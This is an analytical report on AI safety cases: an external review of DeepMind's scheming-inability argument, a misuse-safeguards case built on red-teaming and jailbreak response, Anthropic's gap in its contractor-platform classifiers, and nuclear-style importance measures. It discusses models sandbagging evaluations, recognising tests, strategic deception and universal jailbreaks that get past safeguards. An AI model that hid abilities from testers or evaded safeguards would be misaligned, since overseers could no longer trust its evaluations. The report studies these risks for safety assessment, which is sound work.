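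The evidence that the model lacks these abilities comes from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of each. In the stealth test, the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many tickets as possible, under rules that a separate system checks from time to time. In the awareness test, the model has to notice that the task requires a longer answer than its settings allow. DeepMind concluded from the original tests that its models were "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. In November 2025 it repeated most of the tests on Gemini 3 Pro, which passed three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. The model's scores were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models.

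### How the reviewers worked

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wrote *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* after reviewing the case to test DeepMind's argument and to learn how outsiders should review such cases. Each of the six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield developed with John Rushby. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) had already applied it to a template for arguing that a model is unable to help with cyberattacks. The method separates a case into claims, arguments and evidence, and accepts the conclusion only if no credible doubt remains that could change it. Reviewers record doubts as defeaters, specific reasons why a step in the argument might fail.

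The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their doubts. They then checked its scope and logic, brainstormed routes to harm, worked out four of these in detail and assessed the evidence. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write safety cases tend to look for confirmation that the system is safe.

They also built their own model of the system, since DeepMind had not published one. Its eleven components include memory, tools, access controls, monitors and the people who approve the AI's work. Barrett and colleagues say DeepMind's tests cover only the language model at the centre. That may be slightly unfair to the later tests, in which DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro extra software to help it plan, but even those don't measure how well Google's permissions, monitors and human reviewers work.

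### The routes the reviewers found

Barrett and colleagues looked for routes partly to test the AND gate. A credible route to severe harm that doesn't need both abilities would undermine the first branch of DeepMind's argument, however well the model's test results support the second. They describe four routes:

| Route | Situational awareness needed? | Stealth needed? | The reviewers' view of its plausibility |
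|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens the defences against its successors | Probably | Generally not | Low to moderate, but rising |
| Staff rely on AI so much that they can no longer oversee it | No | No | High unless oversight is strong |
| A misaligned model does severe harm directly | Yes, but less than DeepMind assumes | Yes, but less than DeepMind assumes | Low to medium-high, depending on the harm |
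| An employee's mistake lets a model do severe harm | No, though it would help | No, though it would help | Moderate without further defences |

The first two routes cause harm later, by weakening the defences that should stop a more capable model. The last challenges DeepMind's argument most directly. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer uses a coding assistant that changes the settings of a live service. The change passes the automated checks and a colleague approves it. Under normal variation in traffic, the new settings then cause a chain of failures at Google Cloud, affecting payment processors, airlines and hospitals. The model needs no hidden goal to cause this, so even perfectly accurate tests of stealth could give no warning.

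For each route, the reviewers also list the systems whose failure would allow the harm, including code review, access controls, logging and model shutdown procedures. DeepMind's argument refers only to oversight in general, so nobody could use it to rank these systems.

The evidence for these routes is fairly weak. They came from a group brainstorm, and the reviewers rated their plausibility in words without estimating probabilities. This evidence is enough to question a claim that harm is impossible without stealth, but not to estimate how much risk the claim leaves out.

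Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers always do their own pathway analysis and compare it with the developer's. They advise reviewers to work individually before any group discussion and, ideally, before seeing the developer's analysis, so that it doesn't influence them. Their own team could not fully follow this advice because everyone had read DeepMind's paper, including its three threats, before the brainstorm.

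Developers should describe the whole system and where it will run. They should also provide a log of hazards with an argument that it is complete, numerical risk targets, and an estimate of the remaining risk. If some of this must stay confidential, the reviewers suggest that developers say it exists and show it to trusted outsiders. The reviewers also want a safety case to state when it expires. DeepMind limited its case to immediate successors within four months, but Barrett and colleagues want measurable conditions as well, because developers are working to improve planning and situational awareness to make models more useful.

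### Three counter-cases

The reviewers combined their main objections into three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion, not that severe harm will happen.

One counter-case concerns the tests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to complete a task, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they think two provide meaningful support for DeepMind's claim and two provide weak evidence against it. In one of the latter two, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. The models might also have deliberately done badly on the tests (sandbagging), and DeepMind offers no argument to rule this out. The reviewers find moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the skills tested, but only weak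 support for the claim that it lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in use.

It would be hard to support so strong a claim even with a perfect set of tests. Barrett and colleagues note that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around $10^{-9}$, which no known method can establish by testing a system from the outside. DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts. If a model fails a task in all 50 independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident only that its chance of success is below about 6%. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below $10^{-9}$ would take about three billion failures in a row.

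Another counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind doesn't say who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. The comparison with employees is also doubtful, since AI systems work faster and produce more than people can check, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. People may also trust a system too much after it has worked well for a while.

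The remaining objection is that tests of a model can't justify deploying it without evidence about the organisation around it. For example, developers keep updating their models, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. Aviation and nuclear regulators don't accept product tests alone either. This objection has less to do with missing pathways, but it leads to some of the same safeguards, including control over changes.

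### Two accidents as counter-examples

DeepMind's case for the stealth requirement includes the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues looked for historical exceptions and chose two software accidents.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems worldwide. Barrett and colleagues put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more, but the headline of the news article they cite gives a possible cost to the UK economy of up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

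In each case, the organisation accepted one change that reached a system where a mistake could do enormous damage. Nobody needed unusual skill at hiding anything. On this view, a model with access to similar systems could do similar damage without being as stealthy as the most skilled humans.

How far this refutes DeepMind depends partly on what counts as severe harm. The safety case gives no threshold, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss is less than half the financial threshold, so it isn't an example of severe harm by the reviewers' own definition. The CrowdStrike outage does qualify, but it may not fit a description DeepMind has given elsewhere, of incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity", for which DeepMind left the exact threshold to society.

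Both events were also accidents, while DeepMind was comparing a scheming model to a person who intends harm. An honest mistake may get through review because nobody is looking for it, but a saboteur might still have to hide both the change and the motive. So the accidents don't show how much stealth deliberate sabotage requires, but they do show that ordinary oversight can let a disastrous change through. That is enough to refute the premise as DeepMind worded it, if the CrowdStrike outage counts as severe.

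### The dispute as a fault tree

Suppose that, despite the test results, there is a 0.05 chance that the model has enough stealth and an independent 0.1 chance that it has enough situational awareness. Suppose also that a model with both would cause severe harm. These numbers are invented, but the structure is DeepMind's:

$$Q = 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$$

The barriers in this tree are the model's lack of stealth and its lack of awareness. Both have an FV of 1, since harm requires both barriers to fail. If the model were certain to have enough stealth, the risk would be 0.1, so lack of stealth has a RAW of 20. If it were certain to have enough awareness, the risk would be 0.05, so lack of awareness has a RAW of 10.

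If a person or model proposes a disastrous change with probability 0.5, and ordinary change review misses it with probability 0.01, a route like the CrowdStrike outage adds $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$ to the risk. The total becomes 0.01, ignoring the tiny chance that both routes lead to disaster.

| Barrier | FV | RAW | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of stealth | 1.00 → 0.50 | 20 → 10.5 | 0.10 → 0.10 |
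| Lack of awareness | 1.00 → 0.50 | 10 → 5.5 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| Change review | not in the tree → 0.50 | not in the tree → 50.5 | not in the tree → 0.50 |

Lack of stealth still ranks above lack of awareness on RAW and Birnbaum, because adding a route that bypasses both cannot change their order. But failures of change review now account for half the risk, and change review ranks first on both measures. Its lead depends on how the 0.005 is split between the probability of a disastrous change and the probability that review misses it. If disastrous changes were rarer, with probability 0.1, and review missed one in twenty, its FV would still be 0.50, but its RAW would drop to 10.5, level with lack of stealth.

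The omission also affects what the company should fund. In DeepMind's tree, halving the chance that the model has enough stealth halves the total risk, but with the added route, the same change cuts the total risk by only a quarter. A company that used the original tree might pay for more stealth tests when better change review would help at least as much.

Change review may matter even more than the table suggests. DeepMind treats top human-level stealth as necessary for harm only because it assumes the model will face oversight as good as human employees face. If oversight is weaker, a less stealthy model could do harm. Suppose poorer review doubles the chance of missing a disastrous change and also doubles the chance that the model has enough stealth, from 0.05 to 0.1. Each route then contributes 0.01 and the total risk doubles to 0.02, as it would if change review were a safeguard on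 both routes. The original tree does not show this dependence separately, because it is built into the number for stealth.

Barrett and colleagues also make a more radical objection, that either ability alone might be enough for severe harm. In the tree, this replaces the AND gate with an OR gate:

$$Q = 1 - (1-0.05)(1-0.1) = 0.145$$

The risk is now 29 times the original figure. The two barriers have the same RAW, 6.9, but lack of awareness has the higher FV, 0.69 compared with 0.34. Showing that the model lacks one ability would no longer be enough, so the reviewers recommend that DeepMind show it lacks both.

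The probability of the added route is unknown. If it were 0.0001, lack of stealth would keep an FV of 0.98, and the original tree would be a good guide. If it were 0.05, that FV would fall to 0.09. The accidents and scenarios the reviewers cite make a probability of zero hard to believe, but they don't show which of these two figures is closer to the truth.

### DeepMind's side

DeepMind could answer much of the reviewers' criticism by narrowing its claim. Its paper repeatedly refers to severe harm "via scheming", and the reviewers accept that the case was probably meant to cover only misalignment. If DeepMind limited the top claim to misalignment, an employee's honest mistake would fall outside its scope, and the two-barrier tree could be complete for the harm it covered. The reviewers would still dispute how much stealth and awareness a scheming model needs. But they understood from DeepMind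 that it chose the broader wording deliberately, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is directly relevant to that assumption.

In their appendix on the logic of the case, the reviewers list twenty defeaters and credit DeepMind with having already noted ten. DeepMind had warned, for example, that people might oversee AI less strictly than employees, that its human baselines were few and noisy, and that a model with superhuman coding ability might do harm without much stealth. Most of these concern how high the bar for stealth should be or how well the tests measure the two abilities. The reviewers raised the objection that one ability might be enough. Barrett and colleagues also complain that DeepMind neither estimates the risk that remains from the defeaters it noted nor explains why that risk is acceptable.

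The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Some documents they found missing may therefore exist inside Google. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this, praise DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, and say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision.

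Both readings have some support. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Two months later, however, the company relied on the argument in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. That reply holds only if severe harm requires those abilities.

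The published review doesn't include a reply from DeepMind, but the company has changed how it uses the two abilities. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model with enough of both abilities reaches a "tracked capability level", which triggers periodic assessments of the remaining risk. The assessments cover high-risk uses inside the company and may consider the model's tendencies and the company's defences as well as the model's abilities. DeepMind published this version on 17 April, ten days before the date on the review, so it isn't a response to the published criticism.

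The new framework addresses part of the objection, because the assessment now covers the company's defences once a model reaches the threshold. But the threshold still requires both stealth and situational awareness, so a model that lacks either won't trigger this assessment, even if it has access to systems where one bad change could cause severe harm. Google's other safety practices, which address other risks according to the framework, may well cover such changes. A reviewer would need to see those practices and the model's missing abilities in the same risk model to compare their importance.

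Later tests suggest that it may become harder to show that models lack these abilities. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the system running the scenarios tried to provoke them. The models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which typically made them behave more safely. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that the newer model of that name recognises tests much more often, and that the effect on the results is unclear. These findings are about models' tendencies rather than their abilities, but a model that can recognise a test is also better placed to hide an ability.

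*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) has since raised the reviewers' central objection. It calls it surprising that a scheming inability argument ruled out harm without proving that every pathway needs stealth and awareness. In its example, the complete safety case for a company called RobotCorp fixes this problem by breaking the risk down by pathway and adding controls for the pathways. The argument about the model's abilities then covers only some of the pathways, and the case includes the controls on the others, so a reviewer can assess them.

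## A safety case for safeguards against misuse

DeepMind argued that its model lacked the abilities to do severe harm. A developer whose model plainly has a dangerous ability can't argue this, so it has to show that its safeguards stop people from using that ability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, works through such an argument for a hypothetical developer. Joshua Clymer was also the lead author of the 2024 framework *Safety Cases*. The AI Security Institute says in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that its researchers took part because developers could already measure how well safeguards resist attack, but needed thresholds on those measurements to decide whether to release a model.

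The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the expected amount of some large-scale harm above a threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular pathway. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.
- While the safeguards and the developer's policies remain in place, the risk on that pathway stays below the threshold.
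- The developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective.

Only the second claim rests on a calculation. The first rests on expert judgement, and the third rests on the developer's commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards.

### From red-team hours to yearly risk

To start the calculation, experts write a set of harmful requests meant to represent the pathway. Each red-teamer then tries to get useful answers from the assistant while the safeguards are running. The developer scores every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards. It then plots the number of requests each red-teamer got fulfilled against the time they spent getting past the safeguards.

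Banning red-teamers' accounts during the main test would slow the work and make the results more variable, so the developer tests bans separately. When a red-teamer would have lost an account in the main test, they keep it and the developer adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second red team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks that make it hard to open a new account.

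An "uplift model" converts this time into risk. Suppose a novice with an unsafeguarded assistant makes $v$ requests per unit of time, so that $n$ requests take $n/v$. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further $E(n)$, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{n}{v} + E(n)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{n}{v}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the chances of success, without and with safeguards, after a given time. The novice gets just as far as before, but later. Many will have given up by then, so the yearly risk also depends on their patience:

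$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt \qquad\qquad U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the expected damage from a success, and $f_T$ describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The uplift $U$ is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all. (As printed, the formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ contains the success curve for the unsafeguarded assistant. That looks like a misprint, because it would mean that no safeguarded assistant could ever add risk.)

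In the equations, safeguards deter people only by making them run out of patience. The number of attempts is the same with or without the assistant, so the equations leave out people the safeguards discourage from starting and people who start only because the assistant makes success look possible.

Some invented numbers show how the model behaves. One novice a year starts an attempt. Half of novices would persist for two months, a quarter for four, an eighth for six, and so on. An attempt succeeds after four months with the unsafeguarded assistant and after twenty months with no assistant. If the safeguards add eight months, the expected number of successes a year is

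$$R_{\text{none}} = 2^{-10} = 0.001 \qquad R_{\text{pre}} = 2^{-2} = 0.25 \qquad R_{\text{post}} = 2^{-6} = 0.0156$$

The safeguards cut the risk to a sixteenth of what it would be without them, and the uplift is 0.0146. Doubling the number of attempts would double the risk, but a modest error about novices' patience could raise it more. If half of novices would persist for three months instead of two, a quarter for six, and so on, the risk with safeguards would rise fourfold, to 0.0625. Clymer and colleagues describe their version as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details.

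### The one-month response time

After release, far more people can look for weaknesses in the safeguards than any red team could include. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working throughout deployment and lets it search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past safeguards. If the estimated risk is on course to reach the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month an "arbitrary stand-in" for however long a real developer would need.

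The safety case uses a simulation to check whether reacting to a jailbreak within a month is fast enough. Novices start their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears, which makes the assistant answer as if it had no safeguards. Novices partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the pace they would have without safeguards. Averaged over many runs, the risk climbs after the jailbreak appears, crosses the threshold three months later and eventually levels off. A developer that reacts within one month would therefore keep the risk below the threshold.

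The published result changes only the state of the safeguards, which go from working to useless all at once. Clymer and colleagues offer an interactive version of the model, but they report the three-month figure for only one set of example parameters. They don't report how the figure changes with the number of attempts, novices' patience or the chance of success. They do say that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause the harm within days. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attempts, which seems optimistic, since a jailbreak that works on everything would attract people the safeguards had put off.

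In the safety case, the month begins when the developer identifies the rising risk, whereas the three months begin when the jailbreak appears. This would give the developer up to two months to notice the risk, but a footnote includes noticing in the one month. A reviewer would want to know which is meant, because the continuous red-teaming has to be fast enough to meet whichever limit applies.

### The safeguards inside the calculation

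The simulation comes close to calculating a RAW for all the safeguards as a group, since it compares the risk when they have failed with the current risk. In the invented example, this RAW is $0.25/0.0156 = 16$. The published model can't divide it among individual safeguards, because $E(n)$ combines them into one length of time.

Clymer and colleagues describe refusal training, identity checks, classifiers on both requests and answers, account bans with reports to the police, payments for reported jailbreaks, and daily retraining to close known holes. Refusal training and the classifiers share one measurement. Bans and identity checks have their own, and an appendix describes how a developer could also test the daily retraining separately. The equations count only time, so they leave out the prospect of arrest. This omission is cautious for the top claim because it raises the estimated risk.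 But anyone who ranked safeguards by their effect in the model would conclude that reporting people to the police is worthless.

Suppose that, of the eight months in the invented example, refusal training adds two, the classifiers two and account bans four.

| Safeguard lost | Months lost | Yearly risk | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 2 | 0.031 | 2 |
| Account bans | 4 | 0.063 | 4 |
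| Classifiers, with bans still working | 2 | 0.031 | 2 |
| Classifiers, with bans failing too | 6 | 0.125 | 8 |

In the design Clymer and colleagues describe, the classifiers log suspicious requests, and the developer bans people who keep making them. If the classifiers miss the requests, the bans may never happen, in which case the classifiers have a RAW of 8 and rank first. Bans rank first if the months are simply added up. The red-team result is correct either way, because the red-teamers face all the safeguards working together. The mistake comes from dividing the eight months among the safeguards without checking which of them depend on others.

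The other measures don't resolve this. A novice who succeeds with the assistant's help has passed every safeguard, so they all have the same FV. Birnbaum importance gives the same order as RAW, because perfecting any one safeguard would leave the same small risk from novices working without the assistant.

### Routes outside the calculation

Several routes to harm fall outside the model, some because of its scope and others because of its assumptions. They differ in whether they bypass all the safeguards, pass through only some, or defeat several at once.

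| Route | Why the case leaves it out | Kind of omission | Could it reorder the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model causes harm on its own initiative | Experts judge it incapable of this | Bypasses all | No |
| An outsider removes the safeguards, for example by stealing the model | No outsider seems both motivated and able | Bypasses all | No |
| Another pathway to the same class of harm | Experts judge that only one pathway matters | Defeats several at once | Only if it weakens some more than others |
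| Skilled or well-funded attackers | The case covers help to novices | Defeats several at once | Only if it weakens some more than others |
| Harm from a few requests, or in under two weeks | The model assumes longer attempts | Passes through some | Yes |
| The model behaves well in tests and helps attackers in use | Experts judge this implausible | Passes through some | Yes |
| Staff or contractors with special access | The case covers the public interface | Passes through some | Yes |

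The classification of some pathways depends on details of the system. Another pathway counts as defeating several safeguards because the developer may have trained both the model and the classifiers on requests from the first pathway. Bans would then fail too, since nothing would flag the requests. As a partial remedy, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the safeguards on a task that is especially easy to get through. If the red team fails at that task, it will probably fail at others in the same category.

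Fast attacks are the clearest example of a missing pathway that could distort the ranking. The developer bans people after repeated suspicious requests and retrains its models once a day, so neither safeguard does much against someone who needs only a few answers. Suppose fast attacks add 0.005 successes a year to the invented example, about a third of the modelled risk, and would succeed ten times as often without refusal training. If the classifiers and bans work independently, refusal training's RAW rises from 2 to 3.9 and the bans' RAW falls from 4 to 3.3. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their case is hard to justify for harms that need few requests, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem.

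If a model deceived its testers, refusal training would be less effective than the red team's results suggest, and protection would depend more on the classifiers. Clymer and colleagues dismiss this possibility, partly because they think a model is unlikely to have goals that involve helping novices cause this kind of harm. However, the case in the last row of the table is no longer hypothetical.

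### Anthropic's missing route

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and another on 14 August. The February report covered two threat models involving chemical and biological weapons. For the less advanced one, Anthropic included evidence on how available highly effective universal jailbreaks were and how it had dealt with them. This resembles the approach of Clymer and colleagues. But the company later found a route it had left out, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes.

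From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find a dangerous exchange without going back to the raw transcripts. The vendors that supplied the contractors also vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out the kind of attacker it was worried about.

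This route passed through only some of the safeguards, and a single setting had disabled two others. It resembles the fine-tuning route in the worked example, where customer vetting went from last place to first. A ranking based on the February report would have given the vendors' screening no importance, although it was one of the few barriers left on these platforms. A red team testing the public product would not have found the problem, however skilled it was. The gap lasted eleven months, whereas the hypothetical developer promises to correct a problem within one month of identifying it.

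The missing route may have added little risk. Anthropic had one of its models search every human message from the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-team exercises. Staff read the 62, along with 30 red-team transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low rather than very low. It also wrote that discovering the missing route made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

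The ratings are given in words, and neither The Next Web nor thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a ranking of safeguards. In a separate part of the August report, on misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into the probability of a problem, the harm it would cause and the fraction of that harm left unmitigated. thezvi accepts this as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. He also rejects Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. He argues that having an answer to eight listed pathways is good evidence about unlisted ones only if the company didn't design its defences with those eight in mind. The same objection applies to the first supporting claim of Clymer and colleagues, because the developer builds its safeguards around the one pathway its experts have picked.

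Anthropic avoids a numerical target for the robustness of its safeguards. When it introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025, it wrote that a precise target was difficult to identify because it remained uncertain how far AI could help individuals obtain such weapons. It does measure individual safeguards. In October 2026 it reported comparing an automated red-teaming system with its bug bounties, on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also gives its verdict in words, concluding that the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" from models it treats as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity.

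### Importance measures in published AI safety cases

No published AI safety case appears to give FV, RAW or Birnbaum values for its safeguards. Searches of preprints from 2025 onwards turn up none, though they could easily miss a calculation in an appendix or under another name. Developers may also make such calculations without publishing them.

The necessary methods are already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists probabilistic risk assessment among its example methods for analysing AI risk, but warns that not every method will suit every developer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites both the international standard for fault trees and AISI's work on safety cases. The template in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes sensitivity analysis of parameters among its criteria for good evidence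 from risk models. This analysis would show, for example, how much the result depends on novices' patience, but not that the model omits a contractor platform.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says of layered defences that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Security researchers do something close to an importance calculation when they remove one layer of a defence and see what changes. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) examines defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Of the 19 layered defences in its sample, 16 had been assessed by removing or isolating components. In the paper's own experiment, switching off the stage that decides borderline cases changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what "off" meant. The paper recommends also testing the defence with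 that stage replaced by one that always gives the same answer.

To calculate RAW, the analyst has to make a similar choice about what happens when a safeguard fails. A failed classifier might block nothing but still log suspicious answers, or it might neither block nor log, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms. In the invented example, that choice alone changes the classifiers' RAW from 2 to 8.

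## Nuclear regulation: ranking components with a partial risk assessment

Operators of US nuclear plants have used importance measures since the 1990s to decide which equipment needs the most care. Some of their risk assessments left out fires, earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. The regulator knew about these gaps and wrote its rules to allow for them, so the nuclear industry has practical experience ranking safeguards with an incomplete model.

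### From South Texas to a federal rule

American reactor regulation started from a fixed list of accidents that every plant must be able to withstand. Equipment needed to withstand them counts as "safety-related", and the operator must give it "special treatment", meaning extra testing, inspection, documentation and oversight. In 2005 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, published a guideline for categorizing structures, systems and components (SSCs). The *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* reports that plants' later risk assessments found that some safety-related equipment mattered little to safety, while some equipment outside the category was important.

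NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) describes how the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, tried to act on such findings. In March 1996, its operator asked to relax quality assurance for safety-related equipment that ranked low in its probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). NRC agreed in November 1997, but the operator gained less than it had hoped because replacements for low-ranked parts still had to satisfy separate rules on earthquakes, harsh environments and pressure vessels. In July 1999, the operator asked for exemption from many of those rules too, and NRC approved the request in August 2001. The experience helped persuade NRC to write a general rule, 10 CFR 50.69, which took effect in December 2004.

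The rule is voluntary. An operator that adopts it sorts equipment by safety significance as well as by the old safety-related label. Safety-related equipment of low significance, called RISC-3, loses its special treatment. The operator may not remove this equipment from the plant, and must still inspect and test it and have "reasonable confidence" that it will work. The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*. NEI's *Industrywide Coordinated Licensing of 10 CFR 50.69* describes a joint effort to have every US site apply to use the rule.

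Under NEI's guideline, a component is a candidate for the higher class if it exceeds any one of three thresholds:

- its FV, added up over all the ways it can fail, is above 0.005;
- its RAW is above 2 for any single way of failing;
- the RAW of a common-cause failure that includes it is above 20.

Operators calculate these values both for damage to the reactor core and for a large, early release of radioactive material. In NEI's example, valve A has an FV of 0.0108 and a highest individual RAW of 1.7. The common-cause failure of valves A, B and C has a RAW of 54. Valve A exceeds two of the three thresholds, and all three valves go into the higher class because of the common-cause failure.

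### The advisory committee's letter

While the NRC was preparing the rule, its commissioners asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to evaluate the importance measures that plants wanted to use. The committee replied on 11 February 2000. It preferred to judge a decision by its effect on the frequency of core damage, but nobody had calculated how special treatment changes that frequency. Importance measures were a substitute for that calculation.

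The committee warned in its letter that incomplete assessment of fires, low-power and shutdown operation, and human performance "will distort the importance measures". It added that the measures would have limitations even with a complete, high-quality PRA. Scores for single components can hide the importance of a group, and the thresholds are partly arbitrary. In some applications, a component counted as highly significant if its FV was above 0.005 and its RAW above 2, or if its FV was above 0.1, or if its RAW was above 100. Other applications used different thresholds, and some operators gave one measure more weight than the other. The committee wrote that it was not known how these choices related to the frequency of core damage.

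NEI's valve A shows how much such choices matter. Under the thresholds in the committee's letter, its FV of 0.0108 isn't enough on its own to make it highly significant, and its individual RAW of 1.7 is too low to change that. The valve is highly significant only if the analyst assigns it the common-cause RAW of 54.

A component can also cross a threshold because of a change elsewhere. In Laitonen and Niemelä's example of parallel pumps and valves, making one pump ten times more reliable raises the FV of the valve beside it from 0.08 to 0.33 and its RAW from about 840 to 3,300. With thresholds of 0.1 and 1,000, the valve moves from the lowest class to the highest, even though its own reliability and the plant's margin for coping with its failure are unchanged. Adding a missing pathway to the assessment can move the components it bypasses down a class.

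The committee accepted that a panel of experts would make the final decision, but wanted the panel to know the limits of its method. It recommended giving the panel sensitivity analyses, results from alternative methods and an estimate of what these imply for core damage. It was not surprised that some operators had switched from importance measures to Top Event Prevention Analysis, which selects equipment by the combinations that keep a plant safe.

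### The 1998 exchange

The letter cites an exchange in the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*. In *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) reported that the importance of a group of components has no simple relationship to the importance of the single components. They concluded from this that some common measures are not realistic measures of sensitivity. This matters because an operator may relax special treatment for many components at once.

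Suppose two pumps each fail with probability 0.01, and each has an FV of 0.004 and a RAW of 1.4, so both fall below NEI's thresholds for individual components. If the pumps are on separate pathways, losing both multiplies the risk by 1.8. If they back each other up on the same pathway, losing both multiplies it by 41:

$$1 + 2 \times 0.004 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.01} - 1\right) = 1.8 \qquad\qquad 1 + 0.004 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.01^2} - 1\right) = 41$$

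A reviewer who saw only the individual scores could not tell these cases apart. NEI's threshold for common-cause failures would flag the redundant pair if the PRA included a shared failure of the two pumps. In its guideline, NEI tells analysts to consider adding such an event if the PRA lacks one.

William Vesely, for whom FV is partly named, answered with three pages of "supplemental viewpoints". Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) replied in one page, *Response to ‘Supplemental viewpoints on the use of importance measures’*. Laitonen and Niemelä disagree with the claim, which they attribute to this exchange, that FV and RAW have no direct relation. They cite the formula given earlier, which links the two through the component's failure probability.

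Both positions are partly right. A component with an FV of 0.005 has a RAW of 1.5 if it fails one time in a hundred, 6 if it fails one time in a thousand and 51 if it fails one time in ten thousand. FV alone therefore doesn't determine RAW, but the analyst always has the failure probability too and can calculate RAW from the two. For individual failures, NEI's two thresholds meet at a failure probability of about one in 200. Components that fail more often than this reach the FV threshold first, and more reliable ones reach the RAW threshold first. Using both thresholds therefore treats rare and frequent failures more fairly, though the two are not independent checks.

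Regulatory Guide 1.174, NRC's general guidance on using PRA to change the terms of a plant's licence, similarly warns that rankings apply to individual contributors, not to groups of them. It adds that the rankings don't necessarily match the changes in risk when those contributors change.

### A valve that matters mainly in a fire

Adding fire risk to a PRA can change a component's class. A hypothetical plant has a PRA that covers only internal events, which are accidents that start with equipment failures or mistakes inside the plant, and gives a core damage frequency of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ a year. One valve opens a backup supply of cooling water and fails with probability 0.004. The plant has other supplies in most accidents, so the valve has an FV of only 0.002 and a RAW of 1.5, which put it in the lower class.

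The operator then analyses fires and finds another $1 \times 10^{-5}$ a year. A fire in one cable room would disable the other supplies and leave this valve as the last way to get water to the reactor. The valve's failure plays a part in 3% of the fire risk. NEI combines the two results by weighting each FV by the core damage frequency of its hazard:

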